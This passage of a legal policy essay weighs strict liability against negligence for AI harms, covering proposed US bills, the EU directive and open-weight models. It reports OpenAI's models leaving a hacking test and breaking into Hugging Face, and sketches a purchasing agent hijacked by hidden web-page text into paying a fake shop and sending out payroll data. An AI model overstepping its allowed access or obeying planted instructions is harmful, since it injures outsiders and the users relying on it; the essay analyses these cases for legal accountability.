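Logue sets three conditions for such a scheme. The company must be the party that can avoid the harm most cheaply and that will respond to liability. Consumers must be unlikely to respond to the risk themselves, for instance because health insurers do not charge more to people who use risky AI products. The remaining risk must be insurable, meaning that accidents happen separately rather than all at once. Financial advice fails this last condition because a market crash could ruin every client of an AI adviser on the same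 day, and liability without fault would then make the adviser an insurer against market risk. Logue would keep rules based on care and loyalty to the client for bad advice, and apply strict liability only to failures to carry out instructions.

Neither proposal requires fault, but they otherwise have little in common. The Future of Life Institute wants strict liability for catastrophes and leaves smaller accidents to existing law. Logue wants strict liability where accidents are separate and insurable, which seems to exclude many of those catastrophes.

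Critics mostly oppose a broader rule than either of these. In *Rethinking Robot Liability* (Boston College Law Review), Henderson (2026) opposes applying strict liability to all AI harms on three grounds. First, AI activities differ too much in risk, since an AI treadmill is far less dangerous than an AI demolition robot. Second, negligence and product liability have long adapted to new technology. Third, no theory of tort law explains why victims of AI should have an easier case than victims of people. But Henderson favours field-specific legislation where AI could cause a catastrophe, so the first two objections have less force against a bill limited to catastrophes than against a rule for every AI product.

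### Benefits the company cannot collect

Ramakrishnan's main argument for negligence (second column of the table) is that strict liability will suppress useful products. AI models are general-purpose technologies, like computers or the internet, and such technologies usually benefit many people who never pay for them. Under strict liability, developers would pay for all the harm their models cause but earn money from only some of the benefit.

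The liability rule's effect on a model's behaviour may matter more than its effect on whether a company releases the model. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay whenever someone used an answer for self-harm, so it would train the model to refuse too often. Under negligence, it would pay only when giving the answer was unjustified.

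One reply to this argument dates from 1880, when an English court held the owner of a traction engine liable for a fire that its sparks had started. The court reasoned that a machine should not be used if its profits cannot cover the damage it causes. That reasoning works only if profits measure the machine's value to society.

Shavell and Weil's better reply is to keep strict liability and subsidise the outside benefits. In the worked example, a $3 million payment would turn the company's expected loss of $1 million into a gain of $2 million, and the deployment would go ahead. But the payment must depend on the deployment. A general research grant would not reduce the company's incentive to avoid the $5 million in expected damages. Ramakrishnan makes this point about individual capabilities: a heavily subsidised developer would still block code that a user might misuse, unless the subsidy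 rewarded it for providing that code. He doubts that legislators could design such a precise scheme or will try soon.

Herbosch also points out that early users of self-driving cars pay for the convenience they get now, while much of the benefit of their use comes later, in the safer cars it helps to develop. He accepts that society may have to bear some of the risk in such cases, but thinks developers should generally be liable for defects because they are usually best placed to prevent them.

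The argument from outside benefits is strongest for freely available models and general information, and seems weaker for many commercial agents. When a hospital pays for an agent to manage appointments, most of the benefit goes to the hospital and its patients, and the supplier can charge for it. If liability adds $100 to the price, the hospital will still buy the service if it is worth the higher price. So a single liability rule for everything AI does is likely to be wrong for some uses, as Henderson argues.

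### Misuse and malfunction

A model might teach programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a crypto wallet. Ramakrishnan thinks virtually no court would make the developer pay for that theft, although a general rule of strict liability would require it. He adds the case of a university that carelessly adapts a developer's model for diagnosing rare diseases. The university may be at fault, but making the developer pay would discourage it from sharing its models with anyone.

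Courts have similarly been reluctant to impose strict liability on manufacturers of non-defective components that other companies build into defective products, partly because a manufacturer cannot foresee or insure against every use of its parts. A general-purpose AI model has far more possible uses than a component such as a valve.

Malfunctions are different because the model does something nobody should want it to do, such as stealing or urging a vulnerable user towards suicide. Ramakrishnan accepts that a carefully limited form of strict liability for malfunctions would largely avoid his objections about lost benefits. He still prefers negligence, partly because he thinks it gives a company facing insolvency better reasons to take care.

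The July intrusion looks more like malfunction than misuse, since no user had told OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face. But agents blur this distinction because they choose their own steps. If a user asks an agent to "get the data by whatever means" and it breaks into a competitor's server, the user has given a reckless instruction, but the developer should also have prevented the break-in.

The Future of Life Institute's bill does not separate the two. A developer would be liable for all catastrophic harm that its model caused, including harm from misuse, and the bill's summary gives help with a bioweapon as an example. For models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public, liability would cover only reasonably foreseeable harm and would end five years after release. The bill's high thresholds exclude the programming tutor and the crypto wallet, but a developer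 could still owe damages for an attack that even a careful company would have failed to prevent.

### Proving fault inside an opaque system

The Future of Life Institute argues that requiring proof of negligence places an impossible burden on victims, because a few companies hold the evidence about design, training and safety decisions. Herbosch agrees that the burden is heavy, since an outsider may be unable to tell whether an error came from careless development or from the ordinary imperfection of a good system.

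Ramakrishnan proposes making negligence easier for victims to prove. Courts already let juries infer carelessness from some accidents that rarely happen without it, a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). He would extend this doctrine to models that behave in clearly unacceptable ways. A victim who proved the malfunction could reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the company would have to prove it had been careful.

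The stronger version would bring negligence close to strict liability in many cases, but a company with good evidence of its precautions could still win. That gives companies a reason to take precautions and document them, though the victim of a careful company's agent would go uncompensated.

A possible advantage of negligence is that it gives plaintiffs more reason to uncover how a company behaves. In a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week before releasing the model he used. OpenAI has responded that it tested the model thoroughly and that the model passed. To decide whether OpenAI was at fault, a court would have to examine both accounts. Under strict liability, the plaintiffs could win without raising the safety testing, although Ramakrishnan notes that the hope of larger damages would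 still encourage them to raise it.

An inference of fault helps only with misconduct that is easy to recognise. An agent that gives a plausible but mistaken diagnosis, or slowly corrupts a database, may leave a jury no evidence from which to infer fault.

Even under strict liability, the victim must prove that the agent caused the harm. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, compares this with medical cases in which nobody can know whether proper treatment would have saved the patient. In those cases, some courts award damages for the lost chance. On that approach, if careful training of an agent would have had a 30 per cent chance of preventing a $1 million loss, the victim would receive $300,000. The European Union considered a presumption of causation to help victims but did not adopt one.

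The kind of harm may be a bigger obstacle than proving fault. With narrow exceptions, negligence law doesn't allow claims for purely financial loss or emotional injury. Ramakrishnan writes that if a developer carelessly releases a sales agent that defrauds a customer, existing doctrine may leave the customer with no one to sue. He proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. This duty would cover breaking into computers, so it could help a victim like Hugging Face recover its cleanup costs.

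Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities has a similar gap. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), Duke law professor Porcaro applies the doctrine to the July breaches but concedes that courts have traditionally used it for injuries and property damage, not for stolen data and lost money. Agents mostly work through software, so much of the harm they do will be of the second kind. Moving from negligence to strict liability would not help those victims unless the law also covered their losses.

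### Is frontier AI abnormally dangerous?

Porcaro bases his case on developers' own statements that their models are getting better at breaking into computers and that safeguards against this are imperfect. He argues that if a serious risk remains after everyone has taken care, AI resembles blasting or the handling of nuclear waste. Henson's *I am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024) also starts from the law on abnormally dangerous activities, and pairs strict liability with an insurance scheme like the one for American nuclear power.

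The second condition of the legal test is harder to meet. Under the Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, the activity must not be in common usage. The older Second Restatement treats commonness as only one of six factors. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many developers, which would make the activity more common.

Much depends on how a court describes the activity. Using an AI model is common, but only a few companies still train the largest ones. Explosives are similar in a way, since many people benefit from tunnels but few blast them. However, courts have usually refused to apply strict liability to those who sell dangerous items rather than use them. In gun cases, they have reasoned that the danger lies in improper use, not in the sale. That reasoning protects a developer whose customer misuses a model better than it protects OpenAI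 in July, when the company was running the models itself.

There is no economic reason to exempt common activities from strict liability. Driving, a common activity, is the standard example of one that negligence fails to limit. Shavell made this argument in his 2018 paper "The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities". If he is right, the common-usage condition is a defect in the law rather than a reason to exclude AI, but judges still have to apply it.

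A legislature can avoid the test by naming the activity itself, but it then has to decide which capabilities count. Ramakrishnan compares a model that can attack critical infrastructure on its own with one that finds flaws in sophisticated code and one that finds flaws in simple code. These models differ in risk, and deciding how much risk is too much looks a lot like deciding what is negligent. Their benefits also differ, since a tool that finds flaws helps defenders as well as attackers.

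The Future of Life Institute's bill replaces much of this judgement with numbers. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations is easier to apply than "abnormally dangerous", but is a crude measure of danger. If better methods let a developer train an equally capable model with half the computing power, that model could fall outside the bill.

### Does liability slow innovation?

Opponents of liability often argue that it will hold back innovation. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) responds to one version of this argument from the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who fears that a patchwork of state rules would stifle AI and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Evidence from AI is scarce because the lawsuits are recent. Studies of medical products offer some guidance, but their findings are mixed.

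*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019), a study of medical implants, provides the best evidence of a chilling effect. In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants. The implants began to break up inside patients, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and DuPont's total revenue from the product was a few thousand dollars. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial, but its defense took ten years and more than $40 million. Silicone suppliers faced similar suits over breast implants.

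DuPont stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants, and other large suppliers followed. In a survey from the period, about 60 per cent of suppliers were unwilling to serve implant makers, and they named fear of lawsuits as the main reason.

Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with those for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, where the scandals themselves might have reduced demand. After 1990, patenting of the other implants fell by 36 per cent relative to patenting of non-implant devices. It fell for small and large companies and for minor and highly cited inventions. American companies cut back more than foreign ones, which had easier access to other suppliers. This supports the view that the shortage of materials, rather than a general loss of interest in implants, caused much of the fall. Patenting of the polymers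 did not fall, since implants were a tiny part of that market.

Galasso and Luo estimate, using four common types of implant, that the lost devices cost $4.1 billion to $11.9 billion a year. They call the calculation illustrative. It uses data on devices from a later period and does not fully count the injuries that fewer or safer implants may have prevented.

The case shows that liability can cause harm far from the original accident. Like DuPont, AI developers sell a general-purpose input to many smaller companies, some of which would go bankrupt after a serious failure. A developer that feared lawsuits over medical agents could forbid medical uses. The Future of Life Institute's bill would add to this pressure in one respect, by voiding contracts that make other companies cover a developer's liability. Some suppliers that stayed in the implant market had insisted on such contracts.

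But the comparison is limited, because DuPont had no part in designing the implants, whereas a developer decides how its model behaves and can change it. DuPont also won its trials, so the cost and uncertainty of litigation drove it out, rather than a rule that made it pay without fault. A change from strict liability to negligence would not have removed that cost. Congress addressed it more directly in 1998, with a law that let suppliers of raw materials leave such cases early if they had not helped to design or make the implant. Implant patenting recovered over the next four or five years, although Galasso and Luo do not claim to estimate the law's effect precisely.

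Lawsuits against product makers seem to do less widespread damage. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a major group of lawsuits, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40 per cent less likely to apply to launch a new product in the same category. Competitors in that category also slowed down, but by less.

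The slowdown did not spread to other categories, even closely related ones, and it ended soon after the litigation did. Patenting did not fall. Devices launched during and after the lawsuits were also safer, with fewer reports of deaths and injuries relative to other problems. Part of the delay may come from the law of evidence, because a company that redesigns a product during a lawsuit may seem to admit that the old one was defective.

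Companies might slow down because their products are failing rather than because of the lawsuits. To separate these explanations, Galasso and Luo used two features of regulation that changed the likelihood of being sued. One was a 2008 Supreme Court ruling that protected the most strictly reviewed devices from many state-law claims. The other was a reporting system that kept some accident reports out of public view. Both tests supported the main result. However, the sample consists of large companies, so it cannot show how a seven-year lawsuit would affect a start-up.

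Galasso and Luo review two earlier studies which found that more liability can accompany more innovation. Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that large American manufacturers with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research, although comparing companies at one point in time cannot establish which caused which. Galasso and Luo (2017) found that medical device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' liability for malpractice. The likely explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits want safer equipment, which gives companies a reason to invent it.

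By contrast, Ramakrishnan thinks liability probably drove some useful vaccines off the market or reduced their supply. In 1986 Congress limited manufacturers' liability and created a no-fault fund to compensate people injured by vaccines. One legal scholar he cites credits the change with reviving vaccine research. Vaccines fit the second column of the table unusually well, because each vaccinated person also protects others who pay nothing.

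None of these studies compares strict liability with negligence directly, and most concern medical products that a regulator reviews before sale. They also count patents and product launches, not benefits to society. In the worked example, strict liability removes one new product from the market, which is a loss only if outsiders would have gained more than $1 million from it.

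## Developer, deployer or user: who should pay

Negligence and strict liability determine what a victim must prove, but not whom the victim can sue. A purchasing agent may run on one company's model, browse and pay through a second company's software, and serve a third company's customers. If the agent causes harm, each company can blame the others, and all of them can blame the user's instructions. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few American precedents on who owes damages for a rogue agent or how careful its developer has to be.

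### Whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

Calabresi's work on accidents suggests placing liability on the party that can avoid the harm most cheaply. If a car's brakes fail because of a bad weld, the manufacturer should pay, because it can inspect welds far more cheaply than drivers can.

When an agent causes harm, who could most easily have prevented it depends on what went wrong. The developer can correct a weakness in its model once, for all the products built on it. The toolmaker, whose software connects the model to browsers, email and bank accounts, can limit the agent's access. The deployer knows what the agent is for and can require approval of large payments. The user knows what she wanted, but if she has to check every step, the agent saves her little work.

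The best result often requires precautions from more than one party. Suppose criminals hide instructions in web pages to mislead a purchasing agent, which would cost outsiders $1 million a year. The developer can add a filter that stops 60 per cent of the attacks. The deployer can add an approval step that stops 70 per cent of those that reach it.

| Precautions | Annual cost | Remaining harm | Cost plus harm |
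|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Developer's filter | $100,000 | $400,000 | $500,000 |
| Deployer's approval step | $150,000 | $300,000 | $450,000 |
| Both | $250,000 | $120,000 | $370,000 |

The deployer is the cheaper avoider if only one company acts, but society does best if both act. If the deployer is strictly liable for everything, it will add the approval step. It would then pay up to $180,000 for the filter, because the filter would cut its remaining liability from $300,000 to $120,000. The filter costs only $100,000, so the two companies can agree on a price.

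Unless the developer and deployer make a deal, no division of strict liability between them will lead them to add both the filter and the approval step. The filter costs $100,000 and prevents $180,000 of harm, so the developer will add it only if it bears at least 56 per cent of the harm. The approval step costs $150,000 and prevents $280,000 of harm once the filter is in place, so the deployer will add it only if it bears at least 54 per cent. These two shares add up to more than 100 per cent.

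A negligence rule can get both companies to take precautions, since leaving out either precaution would fail Learned Hand's test. But a court would need good estimates of both companies' costs, and the victims would bear the remaining $120,000.

Such estimates are hard to make because, as Eastland notes, the developer and the user both shape a model's behaviour. When an agent follows a hidden instruction, an engineer may blame the model's training, the software that mixed web text with the user's commands, or the permission to spend $30,000 unsupervised, and all three explanations can be true.

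### Principals, agents and vicarious liability

The law has long dealt with people who act for others. In agency law, a principal authorises an agent to act on its behalf, as a company authorises a buyer to sign contracts. Contracts the agent makes within that authority bind the principal. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. It usually doesn't pay for the wrongs of independent contractors.

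The Third Restatement of Agency treats computer programs, and so AI agents, as instruments of the people who use them, because only a person can be a principal or an agent. This makes it harder to hold a company vicariously liable for what its AI agent does. An employer is liable for a wrong its employee commits, but a program owes no legal duties and so cannot commit a wrong for which the company would be liable.

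Courts could ask whether the agent's act would have been unlawful if a person had done it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* calls this the "Fictive Approach" and warns that it will become harder to apply as agents do things no person can, such as erasing their own memory or communicating in artificial languages. This seems a modest problem for the harms seen so far, because an act like breaking into a company's database is the same whether a person or a program does it.

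If courts treated an AI agent like an employee, they would also have to decide whether its principal was the developer that trained it, the deployer that gave it a job or the user who gave it an order. Courts face a similar problem when one employer lends a worker to another, and they usually ask who controlled the work. But an AI agent's developer controls how the model tends to behave, while the deployer and user control its task and permissions.

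A Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would let people appoint AI agents to deal with online platforms for them. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill does not address when such an agent can legally bind its user.

### Several defendants, and contracts between them

When several companies cause one loss, the rules on whom the victim can collect from matter as much as each company's share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full amount from any one of them, and that company can then seek contributions from the rest. Under several liability, each company pays only its own share.

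Suppose a court holds the deployer 60 per cent responsible for a $1 million loss, the toolmaker 30 per cent and the developer 10 per cent, and the deployer is bankrupt. Under several liability, the victim collects $400,000. Under joint and several liability, she can collect $1 million from the developer, which can seek $300,000 from the toolmaker but will probably never recover the deployer's $600,000.

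The rule protects victims by making solvent companies answer for insolvent ones. It also gives a developer reason to avoid small customers in risky fields, much as DuPont abandoned the makers of implants. American states have adopted different compromises. In California, defendants are jointly liable for financial losses but only severally liable for pain and suffering. Some states are considering bills that would make AI developers and deployers jointly liable, while others would protect companies that follow recognised risk-management practices, according to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*

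Companies can also move losses among themselves by contract. A supplier may disclaim responsibility, cap its liability at a year's fees, or require its customer to cover outsiders' claims. If a deployer pays a developer $60,000 a year under such a cap and owes victims $1 million because of a flaw in the model, it can recover only 6 per cent of that from the developer.

The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that developers routinely use such contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can do little to test or fix the model. If so, the contracts often place liability on the wrong party, although a low price for the model may partly compensate the deployer for accepting the risk. A contract between companies does not normally prevent an outsider from suing the developer. It only determines which company bears the cost afterwards.

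### A developer's test that hacks a stranger

Liability is simpler to assign for the intrusion into Hugging Face, because OpenAI was both developer and deployer and nobody else in the supply chain could share the blame. It is still unclear what Hugging Face could recover.

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), allows criminal charges and private lawsuits. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) explains that a person who knowingly exploited a previously unknown flaw to enter another organisation's systems would commit a crime. Hugging Face could probably meet the law's usual $5,000 minimum for a lawsuit, since the cost of investigating and repairing a breach counts towards it.

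Intent is the obstacle to prosecution under the CFAA, whose main provisions apply to someone who "intentionally" gains access without authorisation. OpenAI's staff intended to run a hacking test, but nothing reported so far suggests that they intended their models to enter Hugging Face. Prosecutors also cannot easily attribute the models' aims to the company. A company's criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees, as Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* explains, and the law does not recognise an AI system as having intent. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats the CFAA's application to the July incidents as an open question.

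In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread across the internet and disabled far more computers than he had expected. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, ruling that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorised access but did not have to prove he intended the damage. That reasoning probably does not apply to OpenAI, because Morris had designed his program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI had not told its models to leave the test.

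If a company knows that its models break out during such a test and runs it again without better controls, a prosecutor could argue that another intrusion was practically certain and that the company therefore intended it. If an escape was only likely, repeating the test would suggest recklessness, which is not enough on its own under the CFAA's rules on access.

The CFAA expressly bars private lawsuits for negligent design or manufacture of software. Hugging Face would therefore have to sue for ordinary negligence under state law, where limits on recovering purely financial losses could block the claim. Stanciuc quotes Weil's conclusion that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

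### "The AI acted on its own"

California's AB 316, in effect since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly at fault.

In an early test of the law, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September under California's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) says the complaint relies on AB 316 to attribute the agents' actions to OpenAI. LASST wants a court order against further hacking, and OpenAI calls the suit meritless, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. California has since sued over the attack too. OpenAI responded that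 the state's suit "appears to single out OpenAI", as Stanciuc (2026) reported on 16 November in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*.

AB 316 may not help LASST as much as it appears to. California's computer crime law applies to someone who "knowingly" gains access without permission. AB 316 removes a defence, but the plaintiff still has to prove knowledge. OpenAI could simply argue that nobody at the company knew the models were entering Hugging Face. A court might decide that this is the banned defence reworded or a separate argument. LASST also has to show that it may sue over an attack on someone else's computers, since the right to sue under the computer crime law belongs to the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data.

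Companies have had little success in distancing themselves from their AI where intent does not matter. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discount after booking. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court was not persuaded by the argument that users can check the answers themselves. Both cases concerned false statements on a company's own service, so there was no dispute over which company in the chain had made them. Blaming the AI is therefore a weak defence to a claim of carelessness, but a lack of human intent is still a good defence to a charge of hacking.

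### A purchasing agent misled by a web page

Suppose a café owner uses an AI purchasing agent that a software company built on another company's model. Criminals hide text on a web page that makes the agent order $30,000 of coffee machines from a fake shop and send the shop the café's payroll file. They then use the file to steal from the café's staff.

The criminals are liable, but probably nobody can find them. The café owner may try to cancel the payment. US law generally limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised credit-card charges to $50, but the card issuer can reply that the owner authorised the agent to use the card. If the agent had ordered the wrong machines from an honest shop, the owner might have to pay, because most American states recognise contracts made by automated systems even if no person reviewed them.

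The owner's rights against the software company depend mostly on their contract, which may limit her claim to a few months' fees. The software company faces similar limits in its contract with the developer. Product liability law would not normally help, because it mainly covers injuries and property damage, not lost money.

The staff never agreed to any of these contracts, and the café may be the easiest party for them to sue. In 2018 Pennsylvania's highest court allowed employees of a hospital group to sue their employer for carelessly storing personal and financial data that thieves then stole. On that reasoning, the café owner could be liable to her staff for giving the agent access to the payroll file. She may have been careless, but current law may thus place much of the loss on the party least able to prevent it. The developer and the software company knew far more about hidden instructions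 and could have guarded against them for all their customers at once.

### The bills and the European directive

Legislative proposals differ in whom they would hold liable and under what standard. Representative Lori Trahan's draft Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act focuses on developers. Stanciuc reports that it would make them responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, and Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue. Trahan released it as a discussion draft, not a bill, according to her press release, carried by Targeted News Service.

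Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would amend the CFAA to cover both developers and operators of agents. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), developers would be liable if they lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes the plan differently, as liability for "reckless" design and deployment. The difference matters because recklessness usually means ignoring a known and serious risk, and a company can fail to take reasonable care without doing that.

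The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Senator Dick Durbin in 2025, treats AI systems as products. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* explains that deployers could be liable if they misused a system or modified it without authorisation. A deployer that had done neither could ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer was available and solvent. Victims could therefore still pursue the deployer if the developer had disappeared or gone bankrupt.

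The European Union has adopted a revised Product Liability Directive that lets victims claim against the makers of defective components as well as the manufacturer of the finished product. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can claim against the importer or certain other companies in the supply chain. Defendants are jointly and severally liable and cannot exclude their liability to victims by contract.

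| | Who pays | Standard | Harm covered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CLAIM Act** | Developers | Liability despite reasonable care | Harm caused by agents | Discussion draft, released 7 October 2026 |
| **AI Agent Accountability Act** (Hawley and Murphy) | Developers and operators | Lack of reasonable safeguards for developers; knowledge of a reckless agent for operators | Damage and loss from hacking | Announced in autumn 2026; reports differ on whether it has been introduced |
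| **AI LEAD Act** | Developers; deployers in some cases | Defective design, failure to warn, broken warranty or strict liability | Harm to businesses and consumers | Introduced in the Senate on 29 September 2025 |
| **EU Product Liability Directive** | Manufacturers, component makers, importers and some others | Defect, without proof of fault | Death, injury, and damage to private property or data | Adopted in 2024; applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 |

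Graham (2026) wrote on 1 October that the senators had introduced the Hawley-Murphy bill (*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). A day later, LaCasse reported only that they had announced plans to introduce it (*US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*).

The designs would apply very differently to the two cases. The CLAIM Act seems to fit the July intrusion best, since a developer's agents harmed a third party. The Hawley-Murphy bill would also fit. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing about its models' hacking ability, since it was testing that ability, so the dispute would be over whether its reduced safeguards were reasonable. The AI LEAD Act fits less well because OpenAI was not supplying a product to anyone. The European directive would not cover the intrusion, because only individuals, not companies, can claim under it and the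 research prototype was not on the market.

The AI LEAD Act looks more useful for the café, whose owner could argue that a purchasing agent that obeys hidden text has a defective design. The Hawley-Murphy bill would add little, since the agent did not hack anyone. Under the European directive, a criminal's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability for a defect, but the directive does not cover stolen money. If the same attack made someone's personal AI assistant delete her family photographs, she could claim for the lost data.

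The EU had planned a second law for many of the remaining cases. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped victims, including businesses, who sued for fault under national law. For example, courts would in some cases have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European company in Hugging Face's position would therefore have to rely on its own country's rules on fault.

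LaCasse reports a proposal that would address the American gap more directly. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested amending the CFAA so that consumers could sue developers and deployers over a cyberattack by an agent. He would reserve strict liability for serious physical injury or death connected with such an attack. The law would then treat stolen data less severely than a hospital shutdown that kills a patient, which seems sensible while most agent incidents are minor.

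### Federal plans to override state law

Most American liability law is state law, so federal attempts to override state AI rules could affect the right to sue. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which Weil opposed partly because it offered no federal replacement. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy (Leake & Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*). The order does not address liability for harm from AI products. An executive order cannot abolish state tort law by itself, so the task force would have to persuade a court that a state law was invalid.

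Congress could override state law directly. Congresswoman Lori Trahan worked with a Republican, Jay Obernolte, on a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, federal law would require large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and undergo audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). A separate Senate draft, the Trump America AI Act, would create a federal duty of care for developers and deployers. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) notes that it would override some state AI rules but might leave states plenty of room to apply their general laws.

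The effect of a federal law on negligence suits would depend on its wording. A law that displaced state safety rules for AI models could leave those suits untouched, but if it displaced every state rule "relating to" AI, defendants might argue that AB 316, or even ordinary negligence, no longer applied to them. The administration would then be relying on lawsuits to keep companies careful while weakening the law under which most victims sue.

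### Should contracts do most of the work?

The policy writer Dean Ball, who worked on AI at the White House in 2025, argues that contracts should be the main way to divide AI risks. A bank might pay more for a model whose seller promises to cover losses, while a hobbyist buys the same model for less and accepts the risk. The parties usually know more about the product than a judge does, and they can rewrite their agreement when the model changes. In the filter example, a contract gets both companies to take precautions without a court having to estimate what each precaution costs.

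Ball does not think every user can look after herself. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he grants that advocates of liability "have a point" and asks whether individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise should bear all these risks. The café owner cannot negotiate with a model developer, and she will probably accept the software company's standard terms without reading them. Competition may improve those terms if buyers can compare them, but few buyers compare how the terms cover rare failures.

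The bigger difficulty is that an injured stranger has no contract. Hugging Face could not have charged OpenAI for the risk of the July test, because it did not know about the test. The café's staff had no say in which purchasing assistant their employer chose. Two companies bargaining freely may even agree to skip a precaution that would cost them $100,000 and save outsiders $180,000, because both gain by skipping it.

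It is therefore reasonable for tort law to determine what the companies together owe to strangers, and for contracts to determine how the companies share the bill. For example, the law could let a victim sue the developer, and let the developer recover from a deployer that had switched off the approval step. The Future of Life Institute's proposed ban on making others cover a developer's liability would prevent some unfair contracts, but also this useful one. A narrower rule could ban such terms only when the other company had no practical way to prevent the harm. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* text may be closer to this, since it includes a title on "unconscionable" limits on liability.

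### Open-weight models and foreign developers

Contracts and lawsuits work less well when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then run the open-weight model on their own machines, often without paying or agreeing to anything beyond a licence. 葉 reports that users can bypass or remove the safeguards of such models. The developer can't see how people use the model, and can't switch it off or repair every copy.

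When a criminal misuses an agent, the most efficient way to avoid harm may have been a precaution that only the developer could take before release, such as withholding a dangerous capability. If the developer is not liable, victims may be able to sue only the criminal. The Institute for Law & AI warns that victims will go uncompensated if they can sue only "small, hostile actors with limited funds". It recommends strict liability for developers, and some deployers, when AI contributes to attacks on critical infrastructure or to biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear harm.

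A developer that gives a model away earns little from each use but could owe damages for all of them, so Ramakrishnan's concern about benefits that developers cannot collect is especially relevant to open-weight models. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban these models, arguing that they strengthen defence and increase transparency. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has questioned that argument. Both sides have a commercial interest in the outcome, Google and Nvidia through open models and Anthropic through closed ones.

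The European directive takes a middle course. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into its own product, such as a robot, is liable for any defects the software causes. This rule works well for ordinary products, but it leaves no manufacturer to sue when a criminal downloads an open-source model directly.

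A related objection is that developer liability favours foreign developers beyond the reach of domestic courts. Suppose an American deployer pays $1 million a year for a domestic model, of which $200,000 covers the developer's expected liability. A foreign developer that can ignore American courts offers an equally risky model for $800,000. If only developers are liable, the deployer can save $200,000 a year by switching, and victims would face the same risk without compensation.

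The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to name someone in the United States who can receive legal papers. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, a developer that failed to do so could not deploy its AI systems in the country, and the Attorney General could ask a court to stop it. The requirement would make it easier to start a lawsuit but would not give plaintiffs access to the developer's assets. It may also not cover an open-weight developer that only posts files abroad and leaves others to deploy them.

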